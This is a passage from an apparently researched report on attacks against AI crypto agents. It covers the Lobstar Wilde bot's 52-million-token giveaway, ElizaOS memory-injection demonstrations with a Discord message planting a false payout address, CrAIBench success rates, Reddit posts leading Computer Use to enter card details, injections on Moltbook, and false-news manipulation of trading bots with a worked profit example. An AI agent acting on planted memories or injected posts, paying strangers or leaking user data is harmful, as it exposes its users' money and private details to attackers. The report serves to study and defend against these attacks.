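An X user called treasure David then replied to one of the bot's posts, writing that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. He included a wallet address. The bot bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR. It checked its balance only after the purchase, found 52 million tokens, treated them all as newly bought, and sent them.

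Pash ultimately blames the 200-character limit, which explains how the bot lost its memory, but even a working memory was a poor safeguard. The gift was still recorded on the public ledger, and probably in the old conversations that the bot had just read. A simpler safeguard would have been a program that recorded how many tokens the purchase returned and sent that number, regardless of what else was in the wallet or whether the model remembered it.

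### The decimal-error theory

Several news reports gave another explanation, from an X user called Branch. According to Branch, the bot tried to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number from a trading service and sent 52,439,000. ForkLog (2026) presents this as a suggestion, while Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, states the numbers as fact and calls the cause a coding error.

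Programmers do make mistakes of this kind. Blockchains record token amounts as whole numbers of a tiny unit, and a program that doesn't convert them will be off by a power of ten. However, tokens launched on Pump.fun normally have six decimal places, so skipping the conversion would multiply the payment by a million rather than a thousand.

The theory also makes it a coincidence that the bot sent exactly what it had. Multiplying the intended payment by a thousand could have produced any number, and the transfer would have failed if that number exceeded the balance. In Pash's explanation, the bot sent everything because it used its balance as the payment amount.

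Branch's figure may look right only because of the prices that day. If the holding was worth $250,000, then $310 was about one eight-hundredth of it, so moving the decimal point in the transferred amount by three places would give roughly the intended payment.

Pash's explanation is therefore more likely. It depends on his word, since the reports include no logs of the new session. But it is unflattering to him, because he builds AI agents for a living and admits he was running an old version of OpenClaw and already knew about this kind of memory loss.

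### What the tokens were worth

The bot posted that it had tried to send a beggar four dollars (the request was for 4 SOL) and had given away "a quarter million dollars". Pash's title puts the loss at $450,000. Both figures are based on quoted prices, which were rising quickly. According to Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, the tokens were worth $250,000 at the time of the transfer and more than $420,000 later.

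SolanaFloor instead says the transfer was worth about $441,000 at the time. That figure probably comes from the transaction page that the bot shared. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story* (Godbole, 2026) reports that the page showed $441,788. Such pages often value an old transfer at the current price, which would explain the gap.

The table shows how the quoted value of the same 52.4 million tokens changed. The February high and low and the price four months later come from CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price*, and the last row from Solana Compass' *Lobstar (Lobstar) Coin Price*.

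| Date | Price per token | Quoted value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2026, lowest price | $0.00021 | $11,000 |
| 22 February, at the transfer | $0.0048 | $250,000 |
| 22 February, transaction page | $0.0084 | $442,000 |
| 23 February, highest price | $0.0153 | $804,000 |
| Four months later | $0.00032 | $17,000 |
| Later still, undated | $0.00004 | $2,100 |

The recipient began selling at once and finished within about fifteen minutes, according to SolanaFloor. He got roughly $40,000. SolanaFloor and Godbole report that he sold all the tokens, but Sikder writes that he could sell "only about $40,000", which may mean that he kept some.

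The low price is what one would expect from such a small market. A trading pool holds a stock of tokens and a stock of SOL, and in the usual design the product of the two stocks stays constant. If the pool holds T tokens and someone sells s more into it, then, ignoring fees,

realised value = quoted value × T / (T + s)

If tokens quoted at $250,000 sold for $40,000, the pool must have held about 10 million tokens, a fifth of what the recipient was selling, and about $48,000 in SOL. If the quoted value was $442,000, the pool held about $44,000 in SOL. In either case, the recipient took most of the pool's SOL, and no sale at that moment could have brought him much more. These estimates are rough because other people were trading during those fifteen minutes, but they are consistent with DexPaprika's later figure of about $139,000 for the pool's tokens and SOL combined, which implies about $70,000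 in SOL.

The same limit would have held the bot to about $40,000 if it had tried to sell the tokens that afternoon, so that figure is a better measure of the immediate loss than $450,000. A patient seller could have got much more over the next day, when far more people were buying.

### Persuasion without an injection

Treasure David's reply was a request with a reason attached, and Pash is right that it was not a prompt injection in the usual sense. It did not pose as an instruction from the operator, cancel a rule or misdescribe a tool, as the winning message to Freysa did. A filter that scans incoming text for injections would have found nothing.

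The bot interpreted the plea well enough and tried to send about the amount the stranger had asked for, but it misread its own balance. It had lost an accurate memory, and nobody had planted a false one. The OECD's AI-written entry wrongly says the bot malfunctioned by misinterpreting the plea.

There were two failures, and the stranger contributed to only one. His reply prompted the bot to pay him, and the accounting error turned a payment of $310 into one of 52.4 million tokens. He had no way of knowing about the crash, and the next beggar the bot chose to pay would probably have received the same windfall.

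The bot probably wasn't deceived. Pash calls the story made up, and a plea that blames a lobster for tetanus, addressed to a bot named after a lobster, reads like a joke. The bot posted that it would laugh if the uncle died. It paid beggars to amuse its followers, so the story didn't have to be true as long as it was entertaining. The bot did ask for evidence later, when it paid people about $500 each for tasks such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial without a phone. It disqualified three people who had submitted AI-generated images or pictures from Google.

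Pash had forbidden very little, so a model that scored better on the laboratories' injection benchmarks might have paid treasure David just as readily. People who saw the bot's public gifts learned that asking could get them a few hundred dollars. By the time of the crash, its timeline was full of people begging and calling it king. Public replies had become a command channel through habit alone, although the bot still chose which requests to grant.

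Pash may have been willing to lose $300 at a time to beggars. The larger loss is easier to prevent. A cap on each payment, like the one in Hua and colleagues' payment rule, would have stopped it regardless of what was in the bot's memory or what it was trying to do.

### Whether it was a stunt

Some people on X suspected that the episode was staged to promote the token. Godbole quotes one who pointed out that the recipient sold quickly and then moved the money to another wallet, which already held $50,000.

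That is weak evidence, because people often move money between their own wallets. The $50,000 suggests only that treasure David was not short of money for his uncle's treatment, and nothing published connects the second wallet to Pash. The quick sale also counts against a conspiracy that included the recipient. Someone who knew a publicity stunt was about to raise the price would have waited, and the tokens were quoted at almost $550,000 by the time SolanaFloor published its report.

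A stunt in which the recipient was an innocent stranger is harder to rule out. Pash could have told the bot to send everything to the next person who asked, and the ledger would look the same. He had a motive, because the bot's wallet earned fees on LOBSTAR trades and the tokens it gave away had cost it almost nothing. But his critics have produced no evidence beyond that motive, and Pash's explanation accounts for the facts without requiring one.

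### What the attention was worth

Pash wrote that people called the bot an idiot and that "every insult generated trading volume". The bot's post about the mistake reached 600,000 views that day, and its account had 17,000 followers by evening. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of LOBSTAR trading within 24 hours. According to Pash, the wallet had started with $50,000 three days earlier and now held more than $300,000.

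That comparison leaves out the tokens. Just before the mistake, the wallet held LOBSTAR with a quoted value of at least $250,000. If most of the original $50,000 was still there, the wallet was also worth about $300,000 on paper before the transfer. It may still have gained a lot of spendable money, but Pash doesn't say how much of the later balance was in SOL and how much was in memecoins at their quoted price.

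Fees from that day's trading probably don't explain the whole increase. At the lowest rate, which applied when the price was above about $0.008, $42 million of trades would have earned the wallet $21,000. Trades at lower prices earned a higher rate, but the wallet would have needed an average of 0.6% to earn $250,000, and Pump.fun's sliding scale applies that rate only to much smaller tokens. The rest may have come from fees on earlier days, trading profits or more gifts.

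Even so, an operator reading Pash's account could reasonably conclude that announcing a funded bot benefits the operator, and that losing money in public does too. The wallet lost tokens that it could have sold for about $40,000, but the mistake brought publicity that few people could buy for that price. Pump.fun's X account joked that it had been too stupid to ask the bot for free money. This incentive gives an operator less reason to install a limit that would make the bot safer but duller.

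The incentive is weaker for a bot without a token, since a theft from it may also attract attention but brings in no trading fees. The fee income also doesn't last. Four months after the peak, daily trading in LOBSTAR was about $57,000, which would have earned the wallet at most about $540 a day. In Solana Compass's later snapshot, daily trading was $102, and the wallet's share was less than a dollar.

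People who bought the token bore much of the cost. Anyone who bought at the highest price on 23 February and kept the token had lost about 98% of their money four months later.

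## Experiments with planted memories and poisoned posts

Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens because it had lost a memory. Attackers can also try memory injection, which means planting false text in an agent's stored memory so that the agent acts on it later. Nobody has traced any of the thefts described so far to this method, although one security vendor suggested something like it, without evidence, for AIXBT. The evidence about memory injection comes from experiments. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed ones on wallet agents.

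### A memory shared by all users

Researchers tested ElizaOS, free software for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots running on it managed over $25 million in early 2025. Separate plugins connect a bot to X, the chat service Discord and its wallet. The model never receives the wallet's private key, but its output triggers the wallet plugin, which doesn't check whether the operator wanted the payment.

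The researchers first gave a bot an X account and a wallet on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network whose coins are worthless. A reply on X then openly asked the bot to send 0.001 ETH to "my other account", implying that the sender owned the bot's wallet. The bot sent it. When the researchers repeated the request on the real Ethereum network, the bot paid again, sending about $2.

When the researchers put tags around posts from X to mark them as data, and told the model not to follow harmful instructions inside the tags, the bot refused the stranger's request. However, this defense failed if the bot's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS keeps the conversation history of every user, app and session in one database, and copies parts of it into the context window when a new request arrives. The model could therefore see the recent transfer, and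 it treated the stranger's request as another request of the same kind.

### A payment diverted from Discord to X

The shared database also allowed a more serious attack. In the researchers' demonstration, a user called Melissa sent the bot a Discord message that imitated the format in which ElizaOS stores past conversations. The message contained a false record naming her own address for payments and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered only the question, but ElizaOS saved the entire message.

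Later, a user called Bob asked the same bot on X to transfer some ETH. ElizaOS retrieved Melissa's text along with the rest of the history, and the bot sent the ETH to her address instead of the one Bob wanted. The transfer was on the Sepolia test network, so nobody lost anything of value.

A filter on incoming posts would not have helped at that point, because Bob's request was genuine and the false text had arrived earlier, on a different platform. An ordinary prompt injection gets one payment if it succeeds, but Melissa's text could divert every later transfer until somebody found it in the database.

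The researchers also tried writing to the database directly. On a test network of Cosmos, another family of blockchains, they added an instruction to replace the recipient of all future transfers. An agent that helps users make Cosmos payments followed it. This attack requires a break-in or a badly configured server. An intruder with that much access might have quicker ways to steal, but a false memory leaves fewer traces because it has no effect until someone requests a payment.

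Giving each user a separate memory would have kept Melissa's text away from Bob. Patlan and colleagues recommend this kind of isolation, although the shared memory also lets an ElizaOS bot apply what it has learned on one platform to another.

### The benchmark

To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks. The main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks on them. In one task, the agent must withdraw as much ETH as the user last staked (locked up to earn a return), and the attacker tries to turn the withdrawal into another deposit. In another, the agent checks the price of ETH and places an order, and the attacker tries to make it buy a different token, supposedly because of the user's security policy. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

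Each attack came in two forms with the same core text. The prompt injection placed this text in material the agent looked up, inside a message that addressed the model and its user by name, a format earlier research had found especially effective. The memory injection presented it as a record of past plans and actions, introduced by one neutral sentence.

The researchers also tested three versions of the operator's instructions to the model. The default version had no special warning. The "secure" version told the model to distrust instructions in its memory or in material from tools, and the "confirmation" version told it to get the user's explicit approval before any transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded across all tasks.

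| Model | Prompt injection: default | Secure | Confirmation | Memory injection: default | Secure | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 58% | 18% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 29% | 5% | 95% | 77% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% | 13% | 78% | 64% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 1% | 1% | 75% | 51% | 40% |

The secure instructions cut the success rate of prompt injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 75% to 13%, but reduced the rate for memory injections only from 78% to 64%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the test, resisted almost every prompt injection without a warning, but acted on about half of the false memories even when it was given one.

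The confirmation instructions seem to protect best, in large part because some agents did nothing when given them. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 122 of the 135 tasks under the default instructions and only 25 under the confirmation instructions, probably because nobody in the simulation was there to confirm. Under the same confirmation instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still completed 101 tasks, but it acted on 40% of the false memories.

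In tasks involving votes and unique tokens, asking for confirmation made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more vulnerable to false memories (60%) than the secure instructions did (31%). At least one of the false memories in these tasks stated that the user had already approved the action, so a model that checked its memory for an approval could find one the attacker had written.

### Why warnings worked less well on memories

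According to Patlan and colleagues, a prompt injection looks out of place in a web page or price feed, while a false memory blends into a history that the agent normally trusts. Some of the tasks also require that history. For example, an agent asked for twice the amount of the last trade has to look up that trade.

Under the secure instructions, the model was supposed to ignore memories that seemed unrelated to the current task. This rule works against careless attackers, but these attackers had written memories about the tasks the agent was doing. Rejecting those memories would require detecting that the events in them never happened, and the model had no second record to check them against.

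The test's design may explain part of the gap. In a transcript the researchers published, the memory reached the model in a message labelled as the user's. Models give such messages more weight than those labelled as a tool's, so a framework that labelled memories differently might get lower rates. The benchmark also showed the model the false memory every time, whereas a live attacker first has to get it saved and then retrieved.

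A smaller test on Browser-Use, an agent that operates a web browser, gave a similar result. The attacker tried to extract a user's name, date of birth and address. Without defences, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Warnings stopped most prompt injections, but a single false entry in the agent's history often still worked.

### Training as a defence

Additional training helped far more than warnings. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. In a test of 121 memory injections in simpler, single-step tasks, the original model followed 103 (85.1%) and the retrained model followed two (1.7%). The retrained model also carried out the user's real request in 85.1% of the attacked tasks, up from 44.6%, so it had not simply learned to refuse.

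This result is promising, but the test was easy because the same team wrote the training examples and the attacks, the tasks took only one step, and nobody tried to find new attacks against the retrained model. Attackers who could adapt, like the automated one in Anthropic's tests, would probably do better.

A recipient allowlist would have blocked the payment to Melissa regardless of what was in the model's memory. Patlan and colleagues consider this option impractical for users who often pay new addresses. They also see manual confirmation as a last resort, since people use such agents to avoid approving each step.

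### Card details and a refrigerator that didn't exist

A false memory works because the agent relies on its own history. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), researchers at Columbia University and the University of Maryland, suspected that agents also rely too much on well-known websites. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, they tested this with an invented German refrigerator. They built a website for it with specifications, a privacy notice and a form that asked for card details. They then wrote Reddit posts about the refrigerator, with instructions for any agent reading them to finish the user's request on that website.

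The agent in the measured trials was Anthropic's Computer Use, which operates a computer through its screen. The researchers put an address and a card number in its instructions, as a user might when asking it to buy something. When it started from the Reddit post, it followed the link and entered the card details in 10 of 10 trials. When the researchers gave it the link to the hostile site directly, it entered them in none of 10.

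They got the same perfect score with posts that led the agent to download and run an unknown program and with posts that made it email the user's mother for money. The simplest posts, with no pictures and little justification, worked best. The researchers had also seen attacks succeed on MultiOn, another commercial agent, but its service shut down before they could count the results.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference between ten and zero to the agent's trust in Reddit. They may be right, but the Reddit trials also included a post with instructions for the agent, and the direct trials did not. Testing the same post on an unknown website would have shown whether trust in Reddit or the instructions mattered.

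The ten trials also all used the same post and began after the agent had reached it, so they don't show how often a shopper's agent would come across such a post. Even for that post, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. Still, the attack needed no knowledge of machine learning, and most people would have recognised the site as a scam.

A bot that reads social media can be manipulated by text on a site that a post links to. The Reddit post contained little more than a link, and the request for card details was on another site, so a filter that looks for payment instructions in posts would miss it. The researchers recommend that agents visit only approved sites and ask the user before opening a new one. This would have stopped the agent at the link even with Reddit on the approved list.

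### Injections on Moltbook

Researchers built the traps in both experiments. Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in January 2026, made it possible to see what people plant outside experiments. Its accounts are supposed to belong to AI agents, most of which run on OpenClaw, but people can easily post through them too. By the end of its first week, the site had about 1.5 million registered accounts, though far fewer ever posted.

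Estimates of how much of the content was hostile range from 0.1% to 10%, mainly because researchers counted different things.

| Source | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* | 19,802 posts, 28–31 January | Posts with hidden or embedded instructions for AI readers | 2.6% |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild* | 483,065 posts and comments, 28 January–5 February | Text that matched patterns for prompt injection | 0.1% |
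| *When Agents Talk* (2026), by 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January–13 February | Malicious posts of all kinds, including scams and theft of passwords or keys | 1.5% |
| Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 137,014 posts and comments, from February | Text that matched a broad list of keywords, including marketing | 10.1% |

The figure from *When Agents Talk* is the most trustworthy, because a security expert reviewed the posts that software had flagged as malicious. Keyword counts are much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues give a bug report about the site's voting system as their example of a prompt injection. A separate scan in the same study found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, nearly nine times its count of injections. Keane reports a rate of 18.85% for a smaller first sample, but the counts given for that sample work out to 8.8%.

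Many of the injections were attempts to gain popularity rather than money. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to one person posted 1,884 messages containing fake system instructions to upvote posts and follow accounts.

None of the studies counts the injections that asked for a payment, but some report closely related categories. Riegler and Gautam found signs of pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a token and then sell it, in 198 posts, or 1% of their sample. In the larger 10a Labs sample, about 210 posts were part of a scam offering automated trading signals, and about 110 contained links to cryptocurrency scams. Two accounts wrote all the trading-signal posts, and 112 accounts posted the scam links.

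Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a direct attempt to steal cryptocurrency. An account attracted readers by claiming that its owner was abusive and that it would reveal the owner's private key. In other posts, it told agents to install a new skill that could transfer funds without confirmation. Some agents analysed the attack in the comments and warned others. Zenity Labs had not verified whether any agent paid.

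No study of Moltbook documents an agent losing money after reading a post there. This is weak evidence of safety, because the researchers collected posts, not payment records. *When Agents Talk* states that it did not try to measure whether the posts had compromised anyone. A theft would have left a transfer on a public ledger, but none of the studies reports looking for one.

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* provides better evidence that live agents acted on what they read. Researchers published posts that encouraged agents to open a harmless link. In less than a week, the link received visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Some of the visitors may have been people or ordinary web crawlers, and opening a link is much less dangerous than sending money. But many OpenClaw agents check Moltbook automatically every 30 minutes, so an attacker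 can reach them while their owners are asleep.

Before the campaign, the same researchers tested posts on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models. The agents mostly ignored crude injections and posts that looked like spam. Stories about a technical project worked much better, especially if they ended with a question. The theft attempt also started with a story.

All of these counts come from Moltbook's first weeks, before Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). They may not apply to the site now, and they apply even less to X, where a bot's readers and attackers are mostly human.

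### Tests on newer models

CrAIBench tested models that are now old, and the labs' 2026 results show that resistance to ordinary prompt injection has improved greatly since then. The Columbia result is probably out of date for the best models too, since Claude Fable 5.1 resisted most attacks even when operating a graphical interface.

Progress on memory injection is harder to judge, because each new study uses its own attacks and tasks. They also measure different stages. The model or its software has to save the false text, retrieve it later and then act on it. If these happen with probabilities w, r and a, each given that the previous stage succeeded, the attack works with probability

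w × r × a

CrAIBench in effect set w and r to 1 and measured only a. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured w, the rate at which models saved a false memory meant to change their later behaviour. As defences, it compared a simple warning, a warning improved by an automatic optimiser, and a strong form of marking outside text as data.

| Model | Simple warning | Optimised warning | Marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
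| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 0.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 89.4% | 0.4% | 78.8% |

Warnings could therefore work very well here, although they did little against false memories in CrAIBench. Timing may explain the difference. When an agent decides whether to save text, it can still see that the text came from outside, but that clue may be gone once the text is saved as a memory. These rates are for the study's basic attack, which was not adapted to the defences.

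Other studies found the saving stage almost undefended. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a document got agents to store a false fact in all 2,520 runs. None of the defences prevented this, but one, a sandbox around the memory tool, cut the share of attacks that later took effect to 11.1%. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that agents stored false memories 98% of the time and acted on them about 60% of the time. Two memory systems were exceptions at the saving stage because they rewrite text before storing it, which sometimes removed the attack.

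Retrieving a false memory doesn't always lead a model to obey it. *MemoryDojo* (November 2026) tested the same attacks on several recent models. With a memory system called Letta, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the planted text every time, but the text changed its behaviour in only 15% of later tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved it 72% of the time, but the attack took effect in 46%. Ranking these two models' vulnerability by the number of poisoned memories in a database would therefore put them in the wrong order.

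The success of a planted memory also depends on what the attacker asks for. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested planted memories with different goals, running ten trials of each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus never gave away passwords or keys. But memories that told agents to install particular versions of software usually worked on almost every model, and GPT-5.5 promoted the attacker's chosen brand in all ten trials, while the older GPT-5.2 did so in four. A newer model can therefore be safer against obvious theft but worse at noticing a biased recommendation. A planted preference for one token could make a trading bot lose a lot of money without looking like theft.

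*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents do better on long tasks if they save a lot and consult their memory often, but that both habits give an attacker more chances. Better models may not remove this conflict. The study also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered memory attacks.

### From laboratory rates to live bots

A success rate of 51% in CrAIBench measures how often a 2025 model acted on a false memory it had already been given, not how often attempts on a live bot would succeed. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly objects that researchers had tested an earlier attack, with reported success rates above 70%, mainly under idealised conditions.

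The wallets were also simulated, with no spending limits or lists of approved recipients. An operator who uses either safeguard can lose much less than the rate suggests. The only real money moved in any of these experiments was the 0.001 ETH.

But some differences favour the attacker. A laboratory usually counts each attack once, while strangers can keep attacking an announced bot. One planted false memory may also affect many payments. ElizaOS and OpenClaw are open source, so an attacker can study how they store memories. A hobbyist may run an old or cheap model to save money. The CrAIBench results for GPT-4o-mini are a warning to anyone who still uses a similar one.

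The comparisons within each study are more useful to an operator than the rates. On the same tasks, the same model resisted nearly all prompt injections but accepted most false memories. A good score on a prompt injection benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a bot is safe if it remembers what strangers tell it.

The Discord demonstration shows that the bots most at risk are those that share one memory among many users and pay addresses that users name. Bankrbot pays on request, so it would meet the second condition, but nothing published shows that it shares memories between users. A bot that only trades has no recipient for an attacker to replace, but in CrAIBench's trading tasks, false memories changed what the agent bought.

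## False posts aimed at trading bots

A bot that trades on a false report can lose money to a stranger, even if it never obeys the stranger's orders or stores a false memory. Nobody appears to have documented a loss from a post aimed at a specific, publicly announced AI trading bot. The evidence that it could happen comes from simulations and from false headlines that moved whole markets.

### From a post to a profit

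The attacker takes a position, for example by buying a token, then posts a false report that should raise the token's price. The bot's software downloads the post along with other news. An older bot converts the text into a sentiment score, such as a number from −1 (very bad news) to +1 (very good news), and trades when the score passes a threshold. A bot built on a language model puts the post in the model's context window with recent prices and the bot's current holdings, and the model decides whether to buy, sell or hold. If the bot buys, its order pushes the price up, and the attacker sells.

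An attacker can profit from false bad news by selling short, which means borrowing a stock and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. People have done this to human investors. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a false report about the company Farmland Partners, published by people who had already taken short positions in its stock.

Suppose a token's trading pool holds 1 million tokens and $100,000, so a token costs 10 cents, and each trade keeps the product of the two amounts constant. A bot has announced that it spends $20,000 on any token with good news.

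| Step | Money | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker buys 47,619 tokens | pays $5,000 | $0.110 |
| The attacker posts a false report, and the bot buys 152,381 tokens | pays $20,000 | $0.156 |
| The attacker sells all 47,619 tokens | receives $7,022 | $0.139 |
| The bot learns that the report was false and sells its tokens | receives $17,978 | $0.100 |

The attacker gains the $2,022 that the bot loses. A 1% fee on each trade would reduce the gain to just under $1,900. If the bot ignores the post, the attacker can sell the tokens back and lose about $100 in fees, so the attack needs to work only about one time in twenty to break even. In practice, other traders would also react, and some might sell before the attacker does.

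In a pool 100 times as large, the same trades would earn the attacker about $20, which is less than the fees. An attacker therefore needs either an obscure token or many bots trading at the same moment. A recipient allowlist would not protect the bot, because the bot is trading in a pool its operator approved.

### What published triggers and positions give away

The attacker in this example knew that the bot would read the post and roughly how much it would buy. Operators sometimes publish such information. A list of the bot's sources shows a stranger where to post, and its trading rules show what to write and which position to take first. Its live positions show whether it has money left to buy with. The rules also help people who post nothing, because anyone who knows that a bot will buy two minutes after a certain kind of news can buy before it does.

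An early example is BOTUS, a trading bot launched in April 2017 by *Planet Money*, a podcast from the American radio network NPR. It read Donald Trump's Twitter feed, bought shares in companies he praised and sold short those he criticised. Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 04102017* (2017) lists the bot's three criteria: whether a tweet was positive or negative, whether it was about a company, and how long to wait before trading. The podcast's staff put in $1,000 of their own money, and the bot posted its progress on Twitter.

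Other people built similar bots that year. The advertising company T3 made one that bet against companies Trump criticised and gave the profits to an animal charity, according to WFAE's *When Trump Tweets, This Bot Makes Money* (2017).

BOTUS was predictable but hard to deceive, because it read only Trump's tweets and a stranger would have had to take over his account to post a false one. It was also too small to be worth exploiting, because a $1,000 order barely moves the price of a large company's shares. Professional traders were probably reacting to the same tweets with far more money. The Next Web (2017) quotes a Bloomberg executive who inferred from almost instant price moves, such as Toyota's, that traders were using algorithms. None of the accounts of BOTUS reports that anyone exploited it.

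Alpha Arena, a contest in late 2025, also made its bots' positions public. The company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, without human intervention. Blockworks reported that people had shared each bot's wallet on X and that Nof1's website showed the 80 most recent trades. Anyone could copy the bots or bet against them.

The models could not read false posts directly because they received only numerical data, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. A false headline could still have affected them indirectly by moving the price. The public positions created another risk. The bots traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. Traders often hold these with borrowed money, and the exchange automatically closes a position when its losses get too large.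 Someone who can see a position can estimate the price at which this will happen and may profit from pushing the market to that price.

Four of the six models lost money, and their combined $60,000 fell to about $42,300. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $4,126 for GPT-5 to $12,231 for Qwen3 Max. The reports don't attribute the losses to manipulation, and bad trading is enough to explain them. Outsiders also had little reason to move a whole market to exploit $10,000 accounts. But a bot with the same habits and a large position in an obscure token would be a more attractive target.

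### Two false headlines that moved whole markets

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.9%, erasing $136 billion of market value, according to The Week. It recovered within minutes.

The timing suggests that automated trading may not have started the selling, although Reuters reported at the time that many people in the market blamed it. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune (2013) that the fastest trading firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet. Programs that trade on news usually respond within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought that people made the first trades and algorithms then joined the selling. Some of those algorithms may have processed the tweet and been ready to sell,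 but Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, know of no published estimate of how many.

A false headline raised stock prices on 7 April 2025. It claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. Hassett had given a noncommittal answer when asked about a pause. NPR (2025) reports that the market's value swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m.

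The rally started before the first post on X, though news reports often say a post caused it. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, found that prices began to climb at 10:09 and that the first post came at 10:11, from an account with about 700 followers. An account called Walter Bloomberg, with 850,000 followers, repeated the headline two minutes later, and the television channel CNBC and then Reuters picked it up. The small account said that trading desks had been circulating the headline since 10:09. The headline's origin remains unknown.

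The people who run the Walter Bloomberg account said they had judged the headline credible partly because the market was moving. A rumour can move prices, and that movement can then make the rumour seem more credible. A bot that checks news against recent prices could make the same mistake.

It is also unclear how much of the buying was automated. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading. Market Index's *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* (2025) says funds and institutions probably drove the rally in a thin market. Both could be right, since funds also use algorithms, but neither gives a figure for the automated share. None of these reports identifies anyone who took a position before either headline to profit from it.

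### Altered tweets and headlines

Researchers had fooled automated stock predictors before language models began to trade. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall. Their data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. They copied a real tweet, replaced one word with a near-synonym and added the result to the model's input as a quote tweet. Their best method for each model reversed 16% to 20% of its correct predictions, compared with 5% to 12% for randomly chosen changes.

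In a simulation, an investor who started with $10,000 and followed one of the attacked models lost an extra $3,200 over two years. But the researchers chose the words using the model's internal calculations, which an outsider would not normally have. Wang also stressed, in an article from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (2022), that they were attacking traders' predictions and profits, not the stock price. The study therefore did not test whether an attacker could profit.

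*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) simulated one program that traded on the sentiment of social media posts and another that could both trade and publish posts written by a language model. The second program learned by trial and error, with its trading results as the reward and no instruction to deceive the first. The researchers concluded that it learned to use its posts to move prices in its own favour.

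Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured how much one day of altered news could cost a simulated trader. The trader started with $1 million and traded ten large American stocks for 14 months, combining price forecasts with a language model's sentiment scores for headlines. It earned 19.2% with genuine headlines. The researchers then reran the simulation for each stock on each day it had news, altering only that stock's headlines for that day.

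One version of the attack replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, and the software failed to recognise the company in 99% of the headlines. This reduced the final return by 3.7 percentage points on average, or about $37,000. Adding text invisible to human readers reduced it by 3.2 points. Altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024 caused the largest loss, 17.7 points, but altering Nvidia's headlines the next day raised the return by 4.6 points. Because one changed trade affects all the later ones, much of the damage depends on luck. The attacker would also have to write the headline or change it before it reaches the bot, which is harder than posting on X.

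### False news and what it cost

Agents that give a language model more control over their trades also react to false news. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave an agent $5,000 to trade about 100 American stocks in a one-month simulation. It earned 7.8% without news and 11.6% with genuine news. When they added invented crises and breakthroughs, it earned 5.3%, less than it had without any news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.8% with the false news and never put more than 19% of its money into one stock, compared with 77% for the freer agent. The smaller positions limited the damage, although the false news still influenced its decisions. These figures leave out trading fees and cover only one month.

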